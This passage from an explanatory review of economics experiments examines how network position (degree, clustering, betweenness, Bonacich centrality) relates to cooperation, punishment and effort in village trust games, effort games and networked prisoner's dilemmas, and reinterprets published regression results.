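The data came from an earlier survey that asked households, among other things, whom they visited, borrowed from, advised and prayed with. Two households had a link if a member of either named someone in the other. About half of the households answered these questions. Links between two households that did not answer are missing, so the survey covers about 73% of possible links. The main analysis uses each person's rank within the village.

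### How much the third party's position mattered

Senders passed on 28 rupees on average. Adding a third party made no significant difference overall, whether or not that person could issue fines, but who the third party was had a large effect. The table compares third parties at the 75th and 25th percentiles of centrality.

| Third party's role | Extra rupees sent, with controls for personal characteristics | Extra rupees sent, without these controls |
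|---|---|---|
| Watches only | 2.6 (9%) | 0.7 (2%) |
| Watches and can fine | 6.0 (21%) | 4.0 (14%) |

The effect with fines has a p-value below 0.01 in every version of the analysis. The effect of watching alone is significant only at the 10% level with controls and disappears without them, though it is more stable when the comparison is between people above and below the median. The researchers attribute the difference between the two rows, 3.4 rupees, to the power to fine. They call this difference significant in most specifications, but the four p-values are 0.03, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.17.

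Central third parties helped most when the sender and receiver were far apart in the network. For the most distant pairs, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of third-party centrality raised transfers by 17.6 rupees when the third party could fine. When the pair were more than two steps apart, senders passed on 12% less with a peripheral third party who could fine than with no third party, and 9% more with a central one.

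Breza and colleagues analysed what senders did in anticipation of punishment and deliberately left out the fines, so these figures don't show how the third parties behaved. If receivers expect a central person to fine them, they may return more. Central people could then issue fewer fines than peripheral people even if they were readier to punish. The experiment therefore shows that a punisher's position predicts other people's cooperation, but not whether central people punish more.

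### Reputation or better information

Breza and colleagues use the term "information effect" for the effect of having a third party who only watches. The information is what the third party learns from the game, not what they already knew. A central person can tell more people that a receiver was unfair and is more likely to deal with the receiver again, so the receiver's reputation outside the game is at stake.

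The researchers' interviews with 60 people in four other villages fit this explanation. They asked each person to imagine that one villager had wronged another in front of a witness. Interviewees expected about 53 households to hear of it if the witness was central, compared with 28 if the witness was chosen at random. In a later field experiment that the paper describes, villagers who were trying to save money received a monitor who got regular updates on their progress. A one-standard-deviation increase in the monitor's centrality raised savings by 14%. More than a year later, other villagers were more likely to know whether a saver had met the goal if the monitor was central. The reputation explanation thus has good support from outside the investment game, but the direct evidence from the game itself is the fragile 9% result.

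Another possible explanation is that central people know more about the sender and the receiver, and so judge more accurately whether a small return was unfair. The paper raises this in a footnote as a reason why peripheral punishers may do harm. This knowledge would matter mostly when the third party can fine, which is also when position mattered most.

If knowledge of the two players mattered, third parties close to them in the network should have been more effective. In the paper's estimates, closeness to the sender or the receiver made no significant difference in either version of the game. Closeness is only a rough indicator of what someone knows, so this counts against the explanation without ruling it out.

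Breza and colleagues prefer a third explanation of the fines, in which central people can punish without fear because few villagers would risk offending them. This resembles the claim that the centre of a star faces no retaliation, although the centre of the laboratory star lost about 10 points a round to punishment by others. In the village, the protection would come from loans, jobs and favours after the game. The village experiment did not record what happened to third parties afterwards, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

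Centrality in a village also arises from people's existing relationships, not from random assignment. The random draw ensured that central third parties did not meet unusual pairs of players, but central and peripheral people could still differ in other ways. Caste, gender and local leadership did not predict how effective a third party was, and controlling for them, and for wealth, education and age, made the estimates larger. A trait the survey did not cover, such as a reputation for fairness, could still have made people both central and effective. Breza and colleagues report that the results reflect eigenvector centrality and not degree. They do not test betweenness or clustering.

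The regressions also contain one estimate of how central people themselves behave. In games without a third party, senders at the 75th percentile of centrality passed on 3.6 rupees less than senders at the 25th. With a third party watching, this gap disappeared, though the estimate of the change is imprecise. The analysis did not control for wealth, caste or education, so central senders may have passed on less because of those differences.

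## Effort and centrality in 25-player networks where position sets the incentive

For the villages and the groups of four, theory gave at most a reason why central players might behave differently, but for one class of games it gives an exact prediction for every position. Players in these games choose how much effort to make, and the value of that effort depends on how much their neighbours make. An extra hour of work may be more worthwhile for a co-author when the other co-author works harder, but less worthwhile for a fishing crew when another crew on the same ground fishes more.

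### The best choice at each position

Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice*, use a standard version in which player i chooses an effort $s_i$ and earns

$$s_i\Big(b + \beta\sum_{j \in N(i)} s_j\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}s_i^2 .$$

Here b is the return on a unit of effort when the neighbours make no effort, N(i) is the set of i's neighbours, and β is the spillover, the amount each unit of a neighbour's effort adds to that return. The last term is the cost of effort. Economists call efforts strategic complements if β is positive, as for the co-authors, and strategic substitutes if it is negative, as for the fishing crews.

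At effort $s_i$, a little more effort costs $s_i$ per unit and returns the amount in the large brackets. Working harder pays until the two are equal, so the best response to the neighbours is

$$s_i = b + \beta\sum_{j \in N(i)} s_j .$$

In a Nash equilibrium, every player makes the best response to the others. This gives one equation per player, and together they have the solution

$$s^* = b\,(I - \beta G)^{-1}\mathbf{1},$$

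where G is a matrix with a 1 for every linked pair of players and 0 elsewhere, I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. The column $(I - \beta G)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ lists the players' Bonacich centralities, so each player's equilibrium effort is b times their centrality. Golub (2018), in *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses*, credits this result to Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, who published it in 2006. It requires the largest eigenvalue of G, multiplied by the size of β, to be less than 1. With a larger positive spillover, players would keep raising their efforts in response to one another without limit.

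The formula adds up the walks that start at a player. A walk moves from neighbour to neighbour and may return to players already visited. The walk of no steps counts 1, each one-step walk counts β, each two-step walk counts β², and so on. Golub interprets each walk as a chain of best responses. If one player gains a reason to raise effort by one unit, each neighbour responds with β units, and each of their neighbours responds with β² units.

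### A core and a periphery

One of the networks that Choi and colleagues used has five core players and 20 peripheral players. Each core player is linked to the other four and to four peripheral players, and each peripheral player has a single link to the core. With b = 10, the equilibrium efforts c in the core and p on the periphery satisfy

$$c = 10 + \beta(4c + 4p), \qquad p = 10 + \beta c .$$

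If β = 0.1, substituting the second equation into the first gives c = 14 + 0.44c, so c = 25 and p = 12.5. If β = −0.1, the same substitution gives c = 6 − 0.36c, so c is about 4.4 and p about 9.6.

Counting walks gives the same answer. A core player can start 8 walks of one step, 36 of two steps and 176 of three. For β = 0.1, the sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.36 + 0.176 + … approaches 2.5, and multiplying it by b gives 25. For β = −0.1, the terms alternate in sign and the sum approaches 0.44. Core players should therefore exert the most effort when β = 0.1 and the least when β = −0.1.

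These efforts are best for each player but not for the group, because players ignore how their effort affects their neighbours. Choi and colleagues show that doubling β in the same formula gives the efforts that maximise total earnings. For β = −0.1, these are about 1.2 in the core and 9.8 on the periphery, and they raise total earnings by 4.5%. Core players would earn less in such a period (6.1 instead of 9.7), but if players took turns in the core, they would all gain over time.

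Everyone can also gain without taking turns. If all 25 players put in half a unit less effort than in equilibrium, core players would earn 11.2 instead of 9.7 and peripheral players 46.0 instead of 45.7. But each player could then earn even more by working harder while the others held back. The game is therefore a social dilemma in which cooperating means doing less than one's own best response, whereas with β = 0.1 it means doing more.

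A player's effort thus indicates cooperation only when it differs from their best response in the direction that helps their neighbours. A core player who chooses 25 is no more generous than a peripheral player who chooses 12.5, since both are maximising their own payoffs.

### How closely effort followed centrality

Choi and colleagues ran both games on the core-periphery network and on a random network of 25 players in which everyone had a different centrality. They held eight sessions of 40 periods for each of the four combinations of game and network, all at the University of Nottingham. Players chose an effort from 0 to 40 and had a calculator to work out their earnings. The computer reshuffled their positions every period, and after each period it showed them the choices and earnings of all 25 players.

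The researchers compared efforts in the last ten periods with the equilibrium. A slope of 1 would mean that effort rose with position exactly as in equilibrium, and a slope of 0 would mean that players ignored position. The standard errors below are calculated from session averages.

| Network and game | Slope (standard error) | Variance in individual choices explained | Average earnings compared with equilibrium |
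|---|---|---|---|
| Core-periphery, substitutes | 0.88 (0.03) | 75% | lower |
| Core-periphery, complements | 0.67 (0.05) | 64% | lower |
| Random, substitutes | 0.68 (0.03) | 32% | lower |
| Random, complements | 0.65 (0.04) | 38% | higher |

Effort rose with equilibrium effort in every case, but less steeply than predicted. Choi and colleagues conclude that players respond less to centrality in the more complex random network. The difference is clear for substitutes but negligible for complements.

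The core-periphery network has only two kinds of position, so the fitted line also gives the average choice in each. The next table compares these averages with three benchmarks, the last from a model of copying explained below. For complements, the most efficient efforts are subject to the limit of 40.

| Game and position | Equilibrium | Most efficient | Copying model | Players' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
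| Complements, core | 25 | 40 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| Complements, periphery | 12.5 | 18 | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| Substitutes, core | 4.4 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Substitutes, periphery | 9.6 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

In both games, core players departed from equilibrium in the direction that hurt their neighbours. With complements, a core player's best response to the others' actual choices was about 23.7, but core players chose 21.3, when more effort would have helped the others. With substitutes, the best response was about 4.2, but they chose 5.0, when less effort would have helped. The gap between choice and best response therefore shows no cooperation by central players.

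### Copying people in similar positions

Choi and colleagues propose that players copied others who had earned more in similar positions, and nothing suggests that the core players meant any harm. Suppose all core players choose an effort of 25 in the game with complements and one of them drops to 24. That player's earnings fall by only 0.5, from 312.5 to 312, but the other four core players each lose 2.5. The player who did less now earns the most in the core, so the others copy the lower effort. Effort stops falling at about 21.2, where a further small cut would reduce that player's earnings as much as those of each other core player.

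In the full model, each player also moves towards a weighted average of everyone's last choices, giving more weight to those who earned more and to those with a similar number of links. Because players copy people whose positions differ slightly from their own, efforts become more alike and the slope flattens. Simulations with the fitted model produced slopes of 0.93, 0.75, 0.66 and 0.50, in the order of the first table. The last is well below the players' 0.65.

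Copying high earners cannot be the whole explanation. In an extra experiment, players could see everyone's choices but only their own earnings, and the slopes were again below 1 in all four cases. The same team later gave a broader explanation in *Behavioral Attenuation in Networks* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2024), arguing that people adjust incompletely to the differences between positions and lean towards choices that generally earn well, even when those choices do not suit their own position.

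Reshuffling may also have made learning harder, since a player spent only about eight of the 40 periods in the core. When Choi and colleagues ran four sessions of each combination with fixed positions, players settled faster. The slope remained below 1 in three combinations but exceeded 1 for complements on the random network, so reshuffling may explain part of the flattening there.

### Centrality or just the number of links

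In the networks described so far, players with more links also have more extreme centralities, so players could have followed the theory by counting their links. Choi and colleagues therefore added two tree-shaped networks in which degree and centrality rank players differently. In the complements network, three players with three links have higher centrality than two players with four links, and all three chose significantly higher efforts than both four-link players. In the substitutes network, the theory predicts less effort from three players with three links than from the only player with four, and two of the three did choose less. The slopes were again below 1.

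An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. Gallo and Yan (2015), in *Efficiency and equilibrium in network games*, recruited 234 people online to play the game with complements. They used a circle of nine players, a wheel (a circle of eight with a hub linked to everyone) and two larger networks of 15 and 21 positions. The computer again reshuffled positions in each of the 40 rounds. Players could always see the whole network, but only their neighbours' efforts.

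The 21-player network consists of two groups of five fully linked players, joined by a chain of three more. Four members of each group also have a neighbour with no other links. Effort could range from 0 to 100.

| Position | Players | Degree | Betweenness (raw) | Equilibrium effort | Average effort, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group member with a single-link neighbour | 8 | 5 | 19 | 77 | 79.0 |
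| Group member linked to the chain | 2 | 5 | 96 | 78 | 79.4 |
| End of the chain | 2 | 2 | 99 | 38 | 40.8 |
| Middle of the chain | 1 | 2 | 100 | 33 | 39.0 |
| Player with a single link | 8 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 34.6 |

Betweenness does not predict effort here. The two kinds of group member have the same degree and clustering (0.6) but very different betweenness, and they made practically identical efforts. Players in the middle of the chain have the highest betweenness in the network but made only half the effort of group members.

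In the last three rows, degree and Bonacich centrality predict different efforts. A player in the middle of the chain has two neighbours who make modest efforts, and a player with a single link has one neighbour who makes a large effort, so both have the same equilibrium effort. If people only counted links, effort would be the same in the middle of the chain as at its ends. Over all 40 rounds, effort in the middle was about 4.9 points higher than at the single-link positions (standard error 1.4), where the equilibrium difference is zero. It was only 1.9 points lower than at the ends (standard error 1.5), where the equilibrium difference is 5.6. Both results fit degree better than Bonacich centrality. About two thirds of those on the two larger networks who explained their choices said they had looked at their number of links, and nobody mentioned their neighbours' links.

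This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each person was in the middle of the chain only three or four times. In the last ten rounds, the median effort in the middle was 34, almost exactly the equilibrium. Gallo and Yan also conclude that efforts in every position of the two larger networks converged to equilibrium. Players may have behaved differently in the tree networks because they learned the efforts and earnings of all 25 players there. They could see what people in the same position earned, so they may have had less need of a rule of thumb.

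Gallo and Yan also found some cooperation, which they call a collaborative norm. Average effort on the circle was 29.3, between the equilibrium of 25 and the most efficient effort of 33. Efforts on the wheel were also above equilibrium, but the norm disappeared on the two larger networks. Gallo and Yan attribute this to the differences between positions, which make it harder for players to agree on who should do what. Because the networks also differed in size, the comparison does not isolate that cause. Gallo and Yan (2023) report the same pattern in the published version, *Efficiency and Equilibrium in Network Games*.

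### Effort that creates position

Chandrasekhar and Jackson (2025), in *Experimenting with Networks*, let motivation, b, differ between players in the same game. A player's equilibrium effort depends on their own b and on that of everyone they can reach, weighted by the walks between them. In the experiments above, b was the same for everyone and positions were assigned at random, so nobody could become central by working hard.

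In Horvath (2024), *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games*, groups of five or nine people chose their own links and played the game with complements for 30 periods. Players linked to those who made the most effort and passed over those who made less, even when linking to them would have been profitable. Links therefore encouraged effort and were also attracted by it. Players made more effort than in the equilibrium for the networks they had built. However, they earned less than they would have in equilibrium with every link in place, because they formed only about 60–80% of the possible links.

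### Position as a source of information

Position can also affect choices by determining whose behaviour a player sees. Charness, Feri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Friendship Paradox* with 320 people in networks of 20. A player's best choice was halfway between the average choice of all the other players and a target that rose with degree: 0 for one link, 10 for two, 20 for three and 30 for four. Well-connected players should therefore choose higher numbers. Because they also have many neighbours, most players see choices that are higher on average than those of the whole network.

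In one of the two networks, the average choice in equilibrium is 10, so a player with two links should also choose 10. If both neighbours have three links and choose 15, a player who assumes they are typical will choose 12.5.

Players made this mistake even though they knew the whole network. At every degree, those who saw only their neighbours' choices chose higher numbers on average than those who saw everyone's. Moving half the players to another position for ten rounds did not correct the mistake. Two people with the same degree and incentives can therefore behave differently because their neighbours do. This is another reason degree alone does not fully describe position.

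### When the best-connected players get their way

Degree also predicted choices in a game where extra links did not increase what a player could earn. *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games* (Broere, Buskens and colleagues, 2019) had 240 people in Madrid and Utrecht choose between blue and yellow in networks of 20. Half of them preferred each colour. Each player made one choice for all neighbours. For each neighbour who chose the same colour, a player earned 10 points if it was the player's preferred colour and 8 if it was not. Neighbours who chose a different colour earned the player nothing. The researchers divided each player's earnings by their number of neighbours. The game is a coordination problem and not a social dilemma, since nobody gains by choosing a colour that none of their neighbours choose.

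In each session, participants played 20 rounds on each of three networks, one random, one clustered and one centralised around a few hubs. Across all three, each extra neighbour multiplied a player's odds of choosing their preferred colour by about 1.13. For a typical player, the predicted chance of choosing it is 65% with two neighbours and 79% with eight. The pooled estimate probably looks more precise than it is, because each person's 20 choices in one position are closely related. When the networks are analysed separately, degree has a significant effect only in the centralised network (p = 0.013), where degrees also vary most.

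Hubs get the outcome they prefer because other players adapt to them. A player whose only neighbour is a hub can earn points only by choosing the hub's colour, whereas the hub can ignore any one neighbour. A simulation of players who adjust towards their best response correctly predicted 96% of choices in the last five rounds on the centralised network, compared with 76% on the clustered network and 59% on the random one.

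Players with an even number of neighbours also chose their preferred colour more often overall. With these payoffs, a player with two neighbours does best to stick with that colour if one of them chooses it, while a player with three needs two to choose it. The effect of having an even number of neighbours was significant on the clustered network but reversed and not significant on the other two, so it is less certain than the effect of degree.

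### Why position matters less in the prisoner's dilemma

In the effort game, the effort that earns a player the most differs by position. When the others choose their equilibrium efforts, a core player earns 312.5 by choosing 25, but only about 234 by choosing the peripheral player's effort of 12.5. In the coordination game, the best colour depends on the neighbours' choices. A player who pursues only their own earnings will therefore behave differently in different positions, and can learn to do so by trial and error.

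In a prisoner's dilemma with no future rounds, defecting earns at least as much as cooperating at every network position, and in a linear public goods game, keeping everything always earns the most. In these games, position can affect behaviour only through something other than immediate self-interest, such as conditional cooperation.

In the effort games, position mainly predicts how people pursue their own interest and is a much weaker predictor of how far they go beyond it. On Gallo and Yan's wheel, the hub's average effort of 51.0 was about 3.1 points above the best response to the others' effort, and the rim's average of 34.9 was 2.8 points above its best response. These margins were similar even though the hub's effort benefited eight neighbours and each rim player's benefited three. The farmers in Maharashtra also gave no more at the centre of a star than at its edge.

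## All three measures in one analysis: a 12-player dilemma with changing links

Most of the experiments so far gave players fixed positions, and few could separate one measure from another. Gallo and colleagues let players cut and form links, and included degree, local clustering and betweenness in the same regressions. They were studying uncertainty and used the three measures only as controls, but their main tables contain 30 estimates of how position relates to punishment and defection.

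### What a link is worth

Each round starts with decisions about links. The computer randomly picks six of the 66 possible pairs of players in the slow version and 33 in the fast one. If the two players are linked, either can cut the link alone. If they are not, either can propose a link, which forms only if the other agrees. Every player then makes one choice that applies to all their neighbours. In half of the groups, each choice has a 15% chance of being reversed. Players learn when their own choice is reversed, but they see other players' choices only after any reversal.

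Two linked cooperators earn 3 points each, and two linked defectors lose 3 each. A defector linked to a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator loses 5. Players without a link earn nothing from each other. If a neighbour cooperates with probability p, a cooperator earns 3p − 5(1 − p) = 8p − 5 points a round from the link, and a defector earns 5p − 3(1 − p) = 8p − 3. Players could see the last five actions of everyone in the group, so the table uses the share of cooperation in those rounds as p.

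| Rounds in which the neighbour cooperated | Value of the link to a cooperator | Value of the link to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | −5.0 | −3.0 |
| 1 of 5 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| 2 of 5 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 of 5 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 of 5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Gallo and colleagues use the same cutoffs to divide players' records. A poor cooperator cooperated at most once in the last five rounds, a middling one two or three times, and a good one four or five times. Any player loses points from a link with a poor cooperator and gains points from a link with a good one. A player linked to a middling cooperator loses points from that link by cooperating and gains points by defecting.

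Players cut links with good cooperators only about 2% of the time when they had the chance, and proposed links to them about 90% of the time. In the slow version, compared with players who had just defected, those who had just cooperated had twice the odds of cutting a link with a middling cooperator and a third of the odds of proposing one.

All groups started fully linked, so a link is missing only if one of the two players cut it earlier. Every proposal to link is therefore an offer to restore a broken link.

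### Leniency and forgiveness under uncertainty

Gallo and colleagues call players lenient if they keep a link with a poor cooperator when they could cut it, and forgiving if they propose a link to one. They adapted the terms from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), which studied pairs of players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the computer reversed one choice in eight and the payoffs could sustain cooperation, players still cooperated 63–77% of the time right after their partner's first defection, versus 13–42% in comparable games without errors. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one successful replication of the study.

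In the groups of 12, uncertainty reduced cooperation. Gallo and colleagues measured cooperation as the share of all 66 pairs in which the players were linked and both intended to cooperate. In the slow version, this share was 25.5% without uncertainty and 14.4% with it (p = 0.003). In the fast version, it was 28.5% without uncertainty and 19.8% with it (p = 0.024). Uncertainty also reduced total earnings. Faster changes made little difference to cooperation (p = 0.345 without uncertainty and 0.071 with it).

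Uncertainty also weakened network punishment, but the effect was clear only in the fast version. There it lowered the odds of cutting a link with a poor cooperator by 61% and more than doubled the odds of proposing a link with one. Gallo and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller loss from a mistake in the fast version, where a given pair gets a chance to change its link every second round on average, compared with every eleventh round in the slow version. A cooperator who keeps a link with a constant defector therefore expects to lose about 10 points before the next chance to cut it in the fast version, and about 55 in the slow one.

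In their account, players give poor cooperators the benefit of the doubt because errors may have reversed some of their choices. That is a better reason for leniency towards middling cooperators than towards poor ones. With a 15% error rate, someone who always intends to cooperate has a middling record 16% of the time, but a poor one only 0.2% of the time. Yet uncertainty reduced the cutting of links to both groups about equally. Players may have overestimated how often errors produce a poor record.

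Players who had intended to cooperate became more likely to switch to defection as more of their neighbours defected, but this action punishment was also weaker under uncertainty. It was weaker in the fast version than in the slow one, which suggests that players rely less on defecting when they can more easily cut a link with the defector. The difference between the two versions is significant at the 5% level with uncertainty, but only at the 10% level without it.

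### The thirty coefficients

Ten regressions include all three measures. Four predict whether a player cuts a link when given the chance, and four predict whether a player proposes one, with separate regressions for each speed and for poor and middling cooperators. The other two predict whether a player who intended to cooperate in the previous round now intends to defect. Each regression uses 16 groups, combining those with and without uncertainty at one speed.

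All ten regressions control for uncertainty, the round, age, gender, trust, attitude to risk, and experience with game theory and experiments. The regressions on links also control for the player's own last choice, and the regressions on defection also control for the share of neighbours who defected.

The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. A dagger marks those that are significant at the 5% level.

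| Decision | Observations | Degree | Local clustering | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut link with poor cooperator, slow | 508 | 0.193 (0.155) | 1.223 (1.211) | −4.723 (6.785) |
| Cut link with middling cooperator, slow | 754 | −0.219† (0.091) | 1.971† (0.978) | 5.967 (4.905) |
| Cut link with poor cooperator, fast | 1,009 | 0.014 (0.051) | −0.401 (0.346) | −3.842† (1.842) |
| Cut link with middling cooperator, fast | 3,735 | −0.068 (0.044) | 0.589 (0.468) | −0.938 (1.538) |
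| Propose link to poor cooperator, slow | 381 | −0.294 (0.272) | −3.809 (2.160) | 14.463 (8.452) |
| Propose link to middling cooperator, slow | 436 | −0.174 (0.124) | −0.609 (1.116) | 2.401 (8.932) |
| Propose link to poor cooperator, fast | 1,979 | −0.189† (0.074) | −1.044† (0.317) | 2.855 (2.051) |
| Propose link to middling cooperator, fast | 2,623 | −0.141† (0.046) | −0.244 (0.310) | 4.984† (2.023) |
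| Switch to defection, slow | 1,985 | 0.253† (0.113) | −1.018 (0.874) | −8.576† (3.417) |
| Switch to defection, fast | 2,335 | 0.130† (0.062) | 0.384 (0.439) | 1.198 (1.485) |

These are logit regressions, which predict the odds of a decision, meaning the chance that a player makes it divided by the chance that they do not. Raising a measure with coefficient b by Δ, while everything else in the regression stays the same, multiplies the odds by $e^{b\Delta}$.

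The betweenness coefficients are much larger than the others only because one unit of betweenness is such a large change. Gallo and colleagues print the formula for raw betweenness, but their averages show that they used normalised betweenness. In the slow version without uncertainty, players had 7.5 neighbours on average, so a group had about 45 links and 21 missing ones. In a group this dense, total raw betweenness is about equal to the number of missing links. That is about 1.8 per player, or 0.032 after dividing by the 55 pairs a player can stand between, and the reported average is 0.034. The same calculation for the other three versions gives 0.034, 0.044 and 0.039, and the reported averages are 0.035, 0.044 and 0.040.

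A full unit of betweenness is the difference between a player who lies between no others and the centre of a star. No one in these groups came near that on average. The coefficient of −3.842 means that lying between one more pair of players lowers the odds of cutting a link by 7%. Mistaking the normalised scores for raw ones would give 98%.

More realistic changes are one more neighbour, a 0.1 increase in clustering and a 0.05 increase in betweenness. For a player with seven neighbours, 0.1 in clustering is about two of the 21 possible links among them. The betweenness change is still large, because it exceeds the average player's score. With a coefficient of −3.842, it multiplies the odds by $e^{-3.842 \times 0.05} = 0.83$, a fall of 17%. The next table shows the change in odds for all 30 coefficients.

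| Decision | One more neighbour | Clustering 0.1 higher | Betweenness 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut link with poor cooperator, slow | 1.21 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| Cut link with middling cooperator, slow | 0.80† | 1.22† | 1.35 |
| Cut link with poor cooperator, fast | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.83† |
| Cut link with middling cooperator, fast | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Propose link to poor cooperator, slow | 0.75 | 0.68 | 2.06 |
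| Propose link to middling cooperator, slow | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| Propose link to poor cooperator, fast | 0.83† | 0.90† | 1.15 |
| Propose link to middling cooperator, fast | 0.87† | 0.98 | 1.28† |
| Switch to defection, slow | 1.29† | 0.90 | 0.65† |
| Switch to defection, fast | 1.14† | 1.04 | 1.06 |

An odds ratio multiplies the odds of an event, not its probability. If a player has a 20% chance of switching to defection, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying them by 1.29 gives 0.32, or a 24% chance.

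Ten of the 30 coefficients are significant at the 5% level (five for degree, three for betweenness and two for clustering). If position were unrelated to behaviour, one or two would be significant by chance on average, so some relationship probably exists. But standard errors calculated from only 16 groups tend to be too small. A common correction is to require an estimate to be at least 2.13 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and three of the ten fall short of that threshold. These are the coefficients of clustering for cutting links with middling cooperators in the slow version, betweenness for cutting links with poor cooperators in the fast version, and degree for defection in the fast version.

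### Better-connected players propose fewer links

Degree has the most consistent results. Players with more neighbours were less likely to propose a link to a poor or middling cooperator at either speed. The association stayed negative when Gallo and colleagues counted anyone who cooperated at most twice in five rounds as a poor cooperator, and when they divided the data by uncertainty instead of speed. Both checks reuse the same decisions, so they do not independently confirm the result.

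Well-connected players may propose fewer links to everybody, rather than being less forgiving of poor cooperators. *Cooperation in an Uncertain and Dynamic World* (Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, also reports regressions for good cooperators. In the fast version of the game, each additional neighbour lowered the odds of proposing a link to a good cooperator by 16%, about as much as for a poor one. A player who refuses a link to a good cooperator is not punishing poor cooperation.

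People with many links may feel they have enough, although links were free and unlimited and a link with a good cooperator earns points, so they had no financial reason to stop adding them. The result may instead depend on who cut the missing links. A player with ten neighbours has only one missing link and may well have cut it and not want it back, while a player with three neighbours has eight, many of which others may have cut, and so has good reason to want them back. The regressions do not control for who cut the link.

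Degree may also partly measure how cooperative a player is. Cooperators tended to have more neighbours and were less willing to link to poor cooperators, and the regressions control only for a player's last choice, not their whole record.

A tendency to propose more links cannot explain the negative coefficient, because players with this tendency should end up with more neighbours, which would make the coefficient positive.

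Degree did not consistently predict who cut links. Of the four coefficients, some are positive and some negative, and the only significant one, −0.219, may result from how degree was measured. In the 2020 version, Gallo and colleagues define degree as the number of links at the end of the round. If they did the same in the later regressions, cutting a link would itself lower the player's degree by one, which would make cutting appear to be associated with low degree.

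### Better-connected players defect more often

Each additional neighbour raised the odds that a cooperator switched to defection by 29% in the slow version and 14% in the fast one. This could be because defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating for each neighbour, whatever that neighbour does, so the incentive to defect grows with each extra neighbour. The hubs in Aragón gained nothing by defecting against a neighbour who defected, so their game was a weaker test of whether people defect more when they have more neighbours.

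The result also fits findings for groups without a network. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2015) found that larger groups cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma with several players but more in a public goods game.

Cooperators tend to have more neighbours, but this cannot explain the result, because it would link higher degree to less defection. Incentives could explain it, but so could a response to the number of neighbours who defected. The regressions hold constant the share of neighbours who defected, not their number. If 30% of neighbours defect, a player with ten neighbours meets three defectors and a player with five meets one or two. If people respond to the number of defectors, the coefficient on degree will include that response.

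Jordan and colleagues give a reason to be cautious. In their game, which also had changeable links, a cooperator paid 50 points per neighbour to give each of them 100. They controlled for the number of neighbours in both the current and the previous round. Among players who had just cooperated, the coefficient for switching to defection was 0.112 per current neighbour and −0.126 per neighbour in the previous round. These almost cancel out, so a player with one more neighbour in both rounds was no more likely to defect. Only gaining a neighbour since the previous round went with higher odds of defecting, by 12%. Among players who had just defected, the coefficients for switching to cooperation had the opposite signs and also nearly cancelled out, at −0.244 per current neighbour and 0.241 per neighbour in the previous round.

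Gallo and colleagues include only one measure of degree, so their coefficient could reflect recent gains in neighbours as well as a lasting difference between well-connected and poorly connected players.

### Clustering and betweenness

The estimates for clustering depend on how the researchers divide the data. In regressions on the 1,517 decisions about whether to cut a link with a poor cooperator, the coefficients are 1.223 for the slow versions and −0.401 for the fast versions, and neither is significant. When the regressions instead separate the versions by uncertainty, the coefficients are 1.791 without it and −1.374 with it, and both are significant. An increase of 0.1 in clustering would raise the odds of cutting the link by 20% without uncertainty and lower them by 13% with it. Gallo and colleagues offer no reason for this reversal, and it is hard to think of one.

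The result for clustering also depends on how poor cooperators are defined. In the fast version, the coefficient on clustering for cutting links with poor cooperators is −0.401 and not significant. If poor cooperators include those who cooperated twice in five rounds, it becomes −0.784 and significant.

Players whose neighbours were more closely linked to one another proposed fewer links in every version of the analysis, but the size of the effect varies greatly. In the fast version, the coefficient for proposing to middling cooperators is −0.244 and not significant. In the 2020 version, which left out betweenness, it was −0.566 and significant. Some of the change may come from the overlap between clustering and betweenness, but the later regressions also add the player's last choice and calculate standard errors by group instead of by person.

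The coefficients for betweenness are imprecise, especially in the slow version, where the 95% confidence interval for a 0.05 rise in betweenness runs from halving the odds of a proposal to a middling cooperator to nearly tripling them. The signs are more consistent. Across the main tables and the two re-analyses, players with higher betweenness cut fewer links in nine of ten regressions and made more proposals in all ten. These players therefore appear to have been somewhat more lenient and forgiving.

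Tolerance alone would create this pattern, since players who keep their links with a defector gain betweenness when others cut theirs. The random-effects regression used here allows for lasting differences between people but assumes that they are unrelated to position. That assumption would be wrong if tolerant people tended to have high betweenness. Comparing the same player at times of high and low betweenness would be a better test.

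In the slow version, 0.05 more betweenness lowered the odds of switching to defection by 35%, while in the fast version it made almost no difference. The two coefficients differ by 9.8, with a standard error of about 3.7, so chance alone would rarely produce this gap. It may reflect a real difference between the versions, but with 30 coefficients, a few surprising gaps are likely.

Betweenness also means less in these groups than in Amsterdam, where C was the only link between two pairs. Two unlinked players who each have seven neighbours in a group of 12 share about five on average, any of whom can connect them. Removing one of these shared neighbours would rarely split the group.

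### Position compared with neighbours' choices

Neighbours' behaviour predicted defection much better than network position did. In the slow version without uncertainty, the coefficient on the share of neighbours who defected in the last round is 4.651. If one more of a player's seven neighbours defects, that share rises by one seventh and the odds of switching to defection rise by a factor of 1.94. The table compares this with the effect of gaining a neighbour while the share of defectors stays the same.

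| Version | One of seven neighbours switches to defection | One more neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, no uncertainty | 1.94 | 1.29 |
| Slow, uncertainty | 1.56 | 1.29 |
| Fast, no uncertainty | 1.69 | 1.14 |
| Fast, uncertainty | 1.32 | 1.14 |

(The regressions estimate one degree effect for each speed, so it is the same with and without uncertainty.)

If the player's chance of defecting starts at 20%, one more defecting neighbour raises it to 33% in the first version, and one more neighbour raises it to 24%. The increase to 24% is the same as the effect of a 5-percentage-point rise in the share of neighbours who defect.

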